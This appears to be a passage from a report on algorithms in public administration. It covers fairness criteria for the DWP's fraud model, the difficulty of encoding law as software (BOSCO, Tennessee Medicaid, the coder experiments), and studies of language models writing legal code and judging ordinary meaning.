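DWP counts a result as good if both ratios point the same way. By that test, the model did well for couples and people who reported an illness, but badly for older claimants and non-UK nationals, and DWP decided to retrain it.

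Other criteria give different results. Staff were about as likely to refuse non-UK nationals as UK nationals after a referral, so the model came close to equal precision. It was not close to equal by Amsterdam's criterion, because non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred and then approved. For couples, precision was very unequal. For example, if staff refused 40% of the single claimants whom the model referred, they would have refused about 10% of the couples. The same cut-off can produce some difference in precision when risk is spread differently within two groups, but a fourfold difference needs an explanation, and it counts as a success under the department's test.

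#### The department's defence

DWP argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest requests from a particular group even if nobody in that group is more likely to cheat. It adds that a member of staff makes every decision to refuse, and that the alternatives to the model are to ignore fraud or to demand evidence from everybody. Before the model was introduced, all claimants had to attend an appointment in person to get an advance.

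The short delay for honest claimants, about one day, is a stronger argument for a low cut-off, because it suggests that false positives do little harm. But one day is a median, and some people who ask for an advance have nothing to live on. The calculation also leaves out honest claimants whom staff refuse, because they are recorded as correct referrals.

The savings are modest too. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official, Schofield (2025) puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. That is at most about £715 per refusal. Schofield credits the department's overall controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly. None of this carries over to the new model, because a review of an existing claim is a different burden from a day's delay. DWP will therefore need to work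 out a new cut-off.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has accepted the department's safeguards. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that officials showed the IMA classified information confirming that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model. This rules out one cause of the disparity, but a model can produce a disparity without using nationality, as Smart Check did.

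The published figures also leave out most of the groups that equality law protects. Too few of the referred claimants had answered the department's equality questionnaire, so the department could test only one protected characteristic, age. The figures on illness and couples use categories that do not match the legal definitions of disability and marriage.

### Choosing a criterion

Each criterion suits some circumstances better than others.

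| Criterion | Main reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | It does not rely on records of past wrongdoing, which may be biased. | It ignores real differences, and random flagging would satisfy it. |
| Equal precision | A flag means the same for everyone, so staff have no reason to suspect one group's flags more. | Honest people in a group with a high base rate face more investigations. |
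| Equal false positive rates | Honest people run the same risk, whatever group they belong to. | It may require a different cut-off for each group. |
| Equal false negative rates | People whom the system should reach have the same chance of being reached. | Measuring it requires checks on people whom the system passed over. |
| Equal false positive share | Each group bears wrongful investigations in proportion to its size. | Honest people in a group with a high base rate still run a greater risk. |

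In a fraud check, the harm falls mainly on honest people who are investigated, which favours equal false positive rates if the records are sound. In a hardship grant, where a positive decision means payment, the worst error is to turn away someone destitute, so the case is stronger for equal false negative rates.

The choice of criterion can conflict with the cost formula. If a wrongful investigation is equally bad for everyone, the formula gives a single cut-off, and false positive rates will usually differ between groups. An agency that sets separate cut-offs to equalise those rates is in effect treating the same error as worse in one group than in another. It may have a good reason, such as a history of over-investigating one group, but it should state that reason and check that the law allows separate cut-offs.

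### Recording the choice

The agency should write down its choices before the system goes live, in enough detail for an outsider to test them. A record for an imaginary council's fraud check might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | A flag leads to a request for three months of bank statements. |
| Cost of errors | A missed fraud counts four times as much as a needless request. The welfare committee agreed this ratio after hearing from claimants. |
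| Cut-off | The costs give 0.2. Staff can check 500 claims a month, which gives 0.35, so the council uses 0.35. |
| Calibration | Of last quarter's claims with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, staff found fraud in 34%. |
| Criterion | Equal false positive rates, because honest claimants should run the same risk. Results on the other four criteria are attached. |
| Groups | Sex, age, nationality and parenthood, and combinations with at least 200 people. There are no reliable data on disability. |
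| Claims not flagged | Staff check 100 a month at random without knowing the scores. |
| Comparison | Caseworkers judged the same claims without the model. |
| Stopping rule | The council suspends the model if one group's false positive rate exceeds another's by a quarter for two quarters running, and chance is an unlikely explanation. |

The random checks matter most, because without them nobody can estimate how much fraud the model misses or how many honest people it does not flag. DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests partly for this purpose, but its fairness assessment does not report false positive or false negative rates by group.

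DWP's public record of the advances model describes its purpose and the human review, but gives no cut-off or cost ratio. DWP withholds the model's design, its training data and how often it is used, citing an exemption in freedom of information law. Secrecy about the inputs is understandable because fraudsters could adapt to them, but it is much harder to see how they could exploit the ratio between the two costs or the reasons for preferring one fairness criterion to another.

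## Turning legal rules into program code

When an agency runs a benefit, a legislature has usually already set conditions for it, and somebody has to turn them into instructions that a computer can execute. In the South African grant, who got paid depended on the meaning of "income". An ordinary benefit scheme raises dozens of such questions, and programmers often settle them without noticing that they are questions of law.

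### Open texture

The standard example, given by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in 1958, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart wrote that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt". *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) applies this distinction to legal software. An official can apply the rule almost mechanically in the core, but has to use judgement in the penumbra. Hart later called this feature open texture. Careful drafting reduces it but cannot remove it, because nobody can foresee every case. For example, a park authority that settled the question of bicycles and skates in 1958 would not have
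 foreseen delivery robots.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in the same year that even the core depends on what a rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably didn't mean to keep out memorials. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. Read literally, it applies to a passenger who nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train, but not to one who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow and is still awake.

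Hart and Fuller point to different risks for a programmer. In Hart's doubtful cases, such as the delivery robot, the program must return a "yes" or "no" whether or not the law supports that answer. In Fuller's cases, the program follows the law's words correctly but defeats its purpose, and the case doesn't look unusual enough for anyone to check. Hart's defenders can reply that most cases are neither doubtful nor perverse, and that a pensions office could not function if staff had to consider the purpose of the law before accepting each date of birth. An agency can sample its decisions to find out how many cases are like Fuller's memorial truck.

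Court decisions can reduce the number of cases in which a rule's application is in doubt. Heydari and Leowald describe an account by the philosopher John Horty, in which each ruling ranks some reasons above others. If a court bans mopeds because they are fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun, it must also ban an equally dangerous motor scooter. A child's tricycle stays legal, but the ruling doesn't settle the case of an ambulance, which involves a reason that no court has yet weighed. This account makes Heydari and Leowald optimistic about putting law into formal languages. Rulings help most in areas where people can afford to go to court, and people refused a small benefit often can't.

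### From a provision to a program

Suppose a council pays a winter heating grant under this invented rule:

> A person aged 66 or over whose household income last month was below £1,200 is entitled to a heating grant. A person living in a care home is not entitled, unless that person pays the full cost of the care.

The coder starts by splitting the rule into conditions that are each true or false. This rule has four: the person is 66 or over, the household's income was below £1,200, the person lives in a care home, and the person pays the full cost.

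Next, the coder defines each term. Must the person be 66 on the day of the claim or the day of payment? Is "last month" the previous calendar month or the last thirty days? Does a lodger belong to the household? The council could settle each of these points in a sentence. It is harder to say whether someone who spends six weeks in a care home after an operation is "living" there, because "living" has open texture.

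Then come the exceptions. Legislation commonly states a general rule and takes some cases out of it, and sometimes puts a few of those back. The code has to keep these layers in order:

```
PAY      if aged_66_or_over and income_below_1200, unless BLOCKED
BLOCKED  if lives_in_care_home, unless pays_full_cost
```

It is easy to misread the last clause as a separate route to the grant:

```
PAY  if aged_66_or_over and income_below_1200 and not lives_in_care_home
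PAY  if lives_in_care_home and pays_full_cost
```

Finally, the coder tests the program on cases whose answers are already known:

| Applicant | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, £900, own home | Pay | Pay |
| Aged 70, exactly £1,200, own home | Refuse | Refuse |
| Aged 70, £900, care home, council pays | Refuse | Refuse |
| Aged 70, £900, care home, pays in full | Pay | Pay |
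| Aged 40, £5,000, care home, pays in full | Refuse | Pay |

The faulty version passes the first four tests and fails the fifth. Four yes-or-no conditions have only sixteen combinations, so the coder can check them all. The two versions give different results for three, all involving care home residents who pay in full but are too young, too well off or both. Larger schemes have too many combinations to check by hand, so teams concentrate on boundaries, exceptions and past cases. Tests like these reveal faulty logic, but not whether the coder has defined "living" correctly, because whoever writes the expected answers usually relies on the same reading of the law.

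The best-known early program of this kind dates from 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, credits them with an early demonstration that code can express and apply legislation. Much of the Act suits this treatment because it consists of definite conditions, such as birth in the country to a parent who is a citizen. But the Act also requires applicants for naturalisation to be of good character, and someone has to tell the program whether they are.

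A newer language, Catala, is designed around exceptions. As Heydari and Leowald explain, the coder writes the general rule and attaches the exceptions to it. If one exception applies, the program returns its answer. If none applies and the conditions of the general rule are met, it returns the general answer. If two exceptions apply at once, it reports a conflict, and if nothing applies, it reports a gap. An ordinary program might instead apply whichever exception the programmer happened to put first, which would hide the contradiction in the law.

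Encoding a law this carefully can also expose mistakes in existing software, though accounts differ on the best-known mistake found with Catala. Heydari and Leowald write that it was a bug in the program that France's family benefits agency used. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, writes that the Catala version matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, a separate project.

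### Three experiments with human coders

Even a speed limit, which seems to require only comparing two numbers, can be coded in very different ways. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, working separately, each write a program to issue tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many, whether its length mattered, and whether to allow a margin. The car had exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

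The researchers deliberately caused some of this spread by giving groups of programmers different instructions, so the experiment does not show how far 52 programmers with identical instructions would diverge. A group that worked from a specification reviewed by lawyers produced more consistent results, but its programs still differed. The experiment does show that "enforce the speed limit" is compatible with very different programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers if they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

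Coders with legal training also encode the same law differently. In late 2020, an Australian research team asked three legally trained assistants to encode parts of the country's Copyright Act. In the first week, they worked alone on the exceptions that let people use protected works for purposes such as study or news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, then worked alone on other sections of the Act. The average share of terms that any two coders had in common rose from 4.27% to 57.64%.

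Much of the early disagreement was about names. The researchers compared the text of each term, so two coders who meant the same thing but worded it differently counted as disagreeing. After the researchers tidied up tenses, capital letters and words like "the", coders shared 39.62% of their terms in the first week and 84.86% in the second. They shared far fewer whole rules, only 16.85% in the first week and 38.72% in the second, even after tidying.

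There were only three coders and the sections changed between weeks, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the meeting. Some of the remaining differences could matter in court. For example, one coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since all three coders could adopt the same mistaken definition.

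#### The bankruptcy experiment

An obvious remedy is to have programmers work with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this with fifteen teams in *Code-ifying the Law*. Nine consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team received the same passage of US bankruptcy law and had up to five hours to build a web tool that would tell users whether the passage applied to them. The passage lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. A court can cancel a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

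Part of the task had a settled answer. Courts consider each type of debt separately, so a person with two types needs advice on both. Only two of the fifteen tools handled this correctly, one from each kind of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought a fraudster could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One participant said this did not seem right but appeared to be what the text meant.

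The law students generally understood the structure, but the code did not preserve it. They wrote outlines or flowcharts that often did not specify what should happen to a person with several types of debt, and their partners filled the gaps by guessing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

"Undue hardship" has no settled definition, although courts use two main tests for it. None of the teams without a lawyer recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Six asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the hardship exception, so its tool told every user that student loans could never be cancelled.

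All six law students saw the ambiguity, and five of their teams resolved it more strictly than the courts do. Many replaced the courts' "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people above it. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, whereas judges also allow for small comforts such as a television or a pet. The sixth team referred users to a lawyer instead of resolving the ambiguity.

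These teams did not mean to be harsh, but they thought a computer needed a definite line, and the ones they could find were strict. To make programming easier, they had therefore made a value judgement about how much hardship a debtor should have to endure. Benefit agencies are tempted to do the same whenever legislation uses a word such as "reasonable" or "exceptional".

The participants' confidence did not match their results. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the law students were.

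The participants were students and recent graduates who finished in an afternoon, so Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. The mixed team that got the structure right is an encouraging example. Its members kept returning to the law as they worked, the law student learned how the program's files fitted together, and the final design was close to code. This is only one team, but it suggests that including a lawyer achieves little unless the lawyer can follow what the programmer is building.

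### Two systems that refused eligible people

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether an applicant qualifies. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was turning down widows who met the conditions, and asked for the program's source code.

According to Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment on the case, Spain's transparency council decided in February 2019 that Civio should get the technical specification, the test results and any other documents explaining how BOSCO worked, but not the code. Two courts agreed, in 2021 and 2024. They held that intellectual property law protected the code, and that publishing it would help attackers find unknown weaknesses. Attackers might then reach linked tax and social security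 databases, or records of who had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence.

The state's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and that each refusal was still an official decision, which a court could check against the law without seeing any code. This holds for one widow's appeal, if she suspects that the refusal is wrong and has the means to challenge it. But an error in the code affects everyone in the same position, including people who never appeal. The specification cannot fully replace the code either, because it describes what the programmers were supposed to build. In the bankruptcy experiment, some tools departed from the law student's flowchart, and nobody could have found this out from the flowchart alone.

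The Supreme Court allowed Civio's appeal on 11 September 2025, nearly seven years after Civio complained to the transparency council, and ruled that the state should provide the source code. At the hearing, Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the conditions with those in the law. Agencies can prepare for such requests by keeping eligibility rules in separate files from the code that handles passwords and databases, so that publishing the rules reveals little that an attacker could use.

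In 2019, Tennessee introduced a new computer system to decide who was eligible for its version of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The consultancy Deloitte was the main contractor, and the system cost more than $400 million. People who had lost their insurance sued in 2020. In August 2024, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. The system had loaded the wrong data, assigned people to the wrong households and made wrong decisions about eligibility. The judge wrote that getting the insurance one is entitled to should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering".

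Medicaid is unusually hard to encode because a person can qualify in many ways, such as low income, pregnancy or disability. Before a state ends the insurance of someone who no longer qualifies on one ground, it has to check the others. A program that stops checking when the first ground fails will cut off people who are still eligible. Some of the bankruptcy tools similarly stopped asking questions once a user reported one type of debt.

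Programmers can also add conditions that no lawmaker approved. Escher and colleagues cite Colorado's benefits system, which asked people applying for food assistance whether they were beggars, a term that appeared in neither the law nor the official guidance.

### The case for rules as code

Supporters of rules as code accept that translating law into code often goes wrong. They blame the fact that governments now write the code in private, after the law has passed, and separately for each system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out an alternative called "law as code" in a consultation in July 2026. A government would publish an official executable version of the law in force, linked to the legal text, for public authorities, courts and businesses to share. The text would remain legally binding, and the code would not decide individual cases.

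Publishing the coded rules is the most direct way to address the problems with BOSCO. If its rules had been public, Civio could have run a widow's details through them and shown where they went wrong, without a long court case. Few agencies publish their rules as code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report by researchers at Georgetown University, found in March 2025 that no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source.

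Supporters also want officials to draft the law and the code together. Before a bill passes, a coder who asks what "last month" means can get an answer from people who can still rewrite the sentence. After it passes, the coder can only guess at the meaning. In Australia, for example, only courts can conclusively settle what a statute means, and they do not give programmers advance opinions.

Joint drafting also carries the risk that drafters will choose conditions that are easy to program, and the bankruptcy teams showed how easily a search for definite lines leads to harsh ones. Vague words are sometimes there for a good reason. "Undue hardship", for example, lets a judge consider all of a debtor's circumstances, which a fixed income limit would not allow.

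The OECD says that elements calling for interpretation or discretion should "remain visible as such, rather than being silently converted into deterministic rules". The Australian copyright coders marked each term that needed human interpretation with an asterisk and a note. For the heating grant, the program could pay or refuse in clear cases and refer anyone staying temporarily in a care home to an official, with the word "living" highlighted.

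Bae gives an example from Germany of a decision that code should leave to people. German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they reach a minimum number. Insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Code can compare the number of operations with the minimum, but it cannot decide whether a doubt is justified. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%.

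Flagging cases that require discretion works only if the agency pays for staff to decide them. An agency with a backlog will be tempted to give those cases a default answer, which would replace discretion with a fixed rule.

The OECD also claims too much when it writes that law as code eliminates the gap between legal text and its application. The three experiments suggest that much of the gap consists of choices about how to interpret the text, and whoever writes a published version still has to make them. Publication would make those choices easier to challenge. But if every agency runs the official code, the interpretation in it will decide most cases until a court rejects it, even though the text is formally supreme. An error in shared code would also reach every system at once, although a correction could too. Publishing a list of the disputed interpretations with the code would at least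 help claimants and their advisers find them.

The approach suits BOSCO well, because the dispute was about whether the program's conditions matched the law. It would have solved only part of Tennessee's problem, since even perfect eligibility rules produce wrong results for people whose data are wrong or who are recorded in the wrong household. The same goes for Australia's Robodebt scheme, which charged welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

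### Language models as coders

Encoding law by hand is slow, and the code needs updating whenever the law changes. In tests on US income tax, Bae found that applying the previous year's rules changed the tax due by at least 1% on half the returns. Language models could make writing and updating the code much cheaper, if the code they produce is reliable.

Early results were poor. In tests that began in 2024, the Georgetown researchers gave GPT-4o, then a leading model, an excerpt from Georgia's food assistance manual and asked it to write a program that decides who has to register for work. With brief instructions, it wrote unstable code that gave incorrect results. With detailed instructions, the results were "partially correct". Breaking the job into a summary, an outline and then code made the results worse, because each step lost details. For example, the outline exempted every carer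 from registering, although the manual exempted only those looking after a young child or someone incapacitated.

GPT-4o did better at filling in a template of rules for each state. It got none of the income or asset limits right without the policy documents, but nearly everything right when it was given them. These tests are too old to measure what models can do now, but giving a model the current legal text is still sensible.

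By 2026, language models could turn much harder provisions into working code. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used 225 scenarios based on British immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and an insurance policy with layers of exceptions. Language models wrote the rules as code, and a separate program applied them. The results matched those of the benchmark's own formal rules in every scenario. Leading models made mistakes when they applied the exceptions themselves, which is a reason to have a model write the code once and then run it. A person can also inspect the code before anyone relies on it.

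A perfect match with a benchmark shows that the models reproduced its authors' reading of the law. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared models with each other instead of with an answer key. They asked nine leading models to encode ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions. They then used a solver, a program that searches through logical possibilities, to find every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. This is the same check as comparing the two versions of the heating grant, but on a much larger scale. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half gave different answers in at least one case.

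Some of the models' disagreements reflected real legal disputes. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial geometry, to infer people's race, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models interpreted the exception as covering any police use, while four others interpreted it as covering only data the police had obtained lawfully. Legal commentators also disagree about the clause. A clearer definition of "law enforcement" would not settle the dispute, because it is about how the parts of the clause fit together.

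Other disagreements were plain errors. EU consumer law presumes that a company did not individually negotiate a contract term it drafted in advance, and a company that claims otherwise must prove it. One model treated the lack of proof as an extra condition that consumers had to meet, which would have left some of them unprotected.

The method cannot find a mistake that all the models share. Vernie and Grabmair also gave the models only the text of each article, without the definitions, official guidance or court decisions that a lawyer would consult, so models with access to those might agree more often. The list of disagreements is still useful to an agency, because each one is a concrete case that a lawyer can decide before the system goes live. Reading the code is no substitute, since Graus also found encodings that looked much alike but gave different results.

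Bae checked code against 10,901 yearly records of whether listed Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, a status that brings advantages in tax, finance and public procurement. The companies state this status in their annual reports. The rules changed in 2015, but a provision at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A coder who read only the main text would miss this provision. When Bae added it to a hand-written program, agreement with the records rose from 83–86% to 89–90%.

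The records also provided evidence on a disputed provision, which lawyers could interpret in two ways once the transition ended. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the yearly records. Bae's reading matched 130 of these, which supports it but does not settle the question.

Bae then had four language models write programs from different selections of the law. In the comparison Bae had planned in advance, no selection worked better across all four models. In further analysis, giving the models the right provisions seemed to help, but the benefit was smaller when Bae judged the programs against the records than against the hand-written program. Part of that difference came from the study's design. Still, a team that grades a model's code against its own reading of the law may overestimate how well the code will work.

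Records have the opposite weakness. They show what people did, which may not be what the law required. A program graded on BOSCO's past decisions would have scored well if it refused widows. An agency should therefore test new code against both past decisions and cases that lawyers have worked out from the law. A lawyer should then examine every case where the two differ.

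## Asking a language model what a rule means

An official who runs the invented heating grant has to decide whether six weeks in a care home count as "living" there. Many courts would start from the word's ordinary meaning, what a competent speaker would take it to mean. In the United States this approach is part of textualism, the theory that judges should read a law as an ordinary reader would. Judges usually rely on their own sense of the language and on dictionaries. They occasionally use surveys or large collections of real texts, and since 2023 a few have also asked a chatbot.

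### The case for asking

In two cases in 2024, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. In *Snell*, the question was whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Deleon*, it was whether someone threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained". Newsom discussed the chatbots' answers in concurring opinions, in which a judge who agrees with the court's result adds separate reasons.

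Newsom's main reason was the range of language the models had learned from. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that "models train on a mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He concluded that they could usefully predict how ordinary people use words. In the second opinion he was more cautious and suggested using models alongside dictionaries to "triangulate" a meaning.

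The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman introduced the term "generative interpretation" for this practice in a 2024 article about contracts. They argued that an imperfect model is acceptable if it is good enough to replace more expensive methods and is harder to misuse. A judge can cite whichever dictionary definition suits the result, and surveys cost too much for most disputes. The same reasons apply to a benefits office, which may have to interpret many disputed words on a small budget.

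### Rewording the question

If a model's answer reflects how people use a word, it should not depend on how the judge phrases the question. Jonathan Choi tested this in 2025 with the five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article. Choi had Claude 3.5 reword each one 2,000 times, gave the new versions to several models, and found that their judgments varied considerably with the wording.

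A supporter could answer that variation matters only when it changes the result. If a model's probability for "covered" falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the insurer still pays, but a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the result. Some of Claude's rewordings also changed the text substantially, as Purushothama and colleagues point out, so a different answer may sometimes have been right.

Their own experiment controls for this by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the format of the question. It uses 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a satnav damaged in a crash is a car "accessory". For each, they asked 15 models the same question in nine formats. The results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta trained to follow instructions, show how much the format can matter:

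| Question about each policyholder | Scenarios that Llama 3.3 70B judged covered |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 43% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 45% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 87% |
| Do you agree that "John is covered"? | 1% |
| Do you agree that "John is not covered"? | 47% |

Swapping "yes" and "no" had little effect on this model's overall rate, but asking it to agree with a statement had a very large effect. A lawyer who knew this could choose the format that favoured the client, and a judge could unknowingly choose a format that favoured one side.

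Across all the models, the answer was the same in all nine formats for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The problem would be smaller for a judge with a good model than this figure suggests. Some of the models were very small, and three, including a mid-sized one, gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. One of the nine formats was a double negative, which people also find hard. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer in all nine formats for only five scenarios, but in at least seven formats for 125 of the 138.

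Rewording a question changes newer models' answers less. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and others (2026), which found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, which put legal problems to three leading models in expert, plain and distressed language, found that the phrasing barely affected one kind of model but significantly affected another. An agency therefore has to test the model it plans to use. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model named in these studies of ordinary meaning, and the results may not hold for its successors.

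### Comparing the answers with people's

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong about how people use a word. In the follow-up study, GPT-5 did not match people's judgments well even when its answers were stable.

Purushothama and colleagues had answers from more than 1,300 American English speakers for the original 138 scenarios, about 30 for each. GPT-4 matched these answers best when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered, and predicted the majority's view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The 83% figure also depends on a cut-off that the researchers derived from the human answers, which a judge facing a new word would not have.

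In one of the misses, an artist filled a bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in it. The tub cracked and the paint ruined the walls. The policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people agreed.

Eric Martínez (2025) got similar figures for GPT-4 on questions from real court cases, but drew the opposite conclusion. The model agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, which Martínez argues is at least as good as the courts' own record of matching the public. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Both arguments have some force. Martínez's comparison is the right one if the model would replace a judge's guess about what the public thinks, but it does not show that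 a judge who sees the model's answer will do better than the judge or the model alone.

#### Simulated surveys

A single answer also hides how divided people are. If 55% of people think a bicycle is a vehicle and 45% do not, "yes" is a poor summary. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, therefore asked GPT-3.5 Turbo each question 100 times and compared the spread of its answers with Kevin Tobia's survey, which asked over 2,800 English speakers whether things such as buses, bicycles and skateboards were vehicles. They found that some prompts failed and one worked best. Choosing a prompt that fits known answers is reasonable, but it also needs to work for words that nobody has surveyed.

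In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate all 2,835 of Tobia's participants, giving each a realistic demographic profile. The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the human ones (p = 0.915). Kruse proposes a court bot with a locked prompt to stop the parties from rewording the question until they get the answer they want.

The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the simulated and human answers followed the same distribution, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 92% of the time. This figure is not the probability that the distributions are the same.

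A statistical test can miss a real difference when it has too little data. Suppose 12 of 20 people call an electric scooter a vehicle, but only 8 of 20 simulated people do. The majorities disagree, yet a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is not significant. With 2,000 in each group, the same percentages would practically rule out chance.

Pooling the results can also hide differences. Suppose 80% of people count a bicycle as a vehicle and 30% count a canoe, but the simulation reverses the two figures. A test that compares the two sets of figures without matching them by object will find a perfect match. A judge with a case about a canoe needs to know how closely the simulation matches people's answers about canoes.

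To show that a simulation matches, researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap they would tolerate, say five percentage points for each object, and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. This takes a lot of data, because even with 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated people, the margin of error on the difference can be over four points. Adding simulated people improves the estimate of what the model outputs but gives no more information about the public.

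Kruse also discusses the possibility that GPT-4o had learned from Tobia's study, which appeared in 2020. A survey on different words, run after the model's training ended, would be a stronger test. It would also be closer to what courts want, since they don't need to simulate a survey that already exists.

#### Judgments about what is reasonable

Many rules depend on what is reasonable as well as on what a word means. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) used several models to repeat an experiment on how people judge carelessness. People in the original study cared more about whether others usually take a precaution than about whether it is worth its cost, and the models showed the same pattern. The paper argues that a model that had only memorised legal doctrine would have shown the opposite pattern.

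A consistent lean towards one side is a problem even when models match the direction of people's judgments. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people with models from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 25 questions of reasonableness. The models' typical answers were fairly close to people's, but their answers varied less and were more favourable to governments and corporations. On 19 questions the models' answers were significantly higher or lower than people's, though the difference was extreme on only four. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings.

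A model's tendency to favour governments matters more to a benefits agency than to most courts, because the agency is a party to every dispute about its own rules. If the agency consults such a model, claimants will lose some borderline cases that a panel of ordinary people would have decided in their favour.

### Whether usage can settle the law

Some critics would object even to a perfect simulation. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, distinguish whether a method gives consistent results from whether it measures the right thing. A large, careful survey asking breakfast-cereal buyers how hot the sun's surface is could give consistent results without measuring the temperature. They also argue that a court's ruling is legitimate because the judge reasoned from the legal sources to the result. A model can produce a persuasive opinion without reasoning this way,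 so the opinion's persuasiveness is not evidence that it did.

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) doubt that chatbots measure even ordinary usage. Training text is not a fair sample of how people talk, and developers do not design chatbots to make correct statements about language. A model asked to define "landscaping" may well be imitating dictionaries and online discussions of the word, so a judge who consults it after a dictionary may be counting the same evidence twice.

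Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement, and that collecting the public's views on a word has no democratic authority. Unlike legislators, the people whose writing ends up in a training set were not elected to pass laws through a set procedure. For example, a poll on whether Fuller's army truck counts as a vehicle would not settle whether the park authority should admit it as a memorial.

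This objection applies equally to dictionaries and human surveys. A textualist can reply that the legislature chose those words for the public to read, so following their usual meaning respects the vote. A model's report of the usual meaning is useful only to readers who accept this reply, and they still need evidence that the report is accurate.

#### The hidden-clause experiment

Grimmelman and colleagues also argued that no experiment could show that a model had interpreted a text correctly, because there is no independent record of the right answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, designed an experiment to meet this objection. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and asked people and several language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance.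 Lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%.

When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions shifted in the same direction, so the models were not just recalling standard clauses. But general expectations about such deals still accounted for about two-thirds of their success. The models were almost always right when the hidden clause was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Even on the unusual clauses, they did better than every group of people tested.

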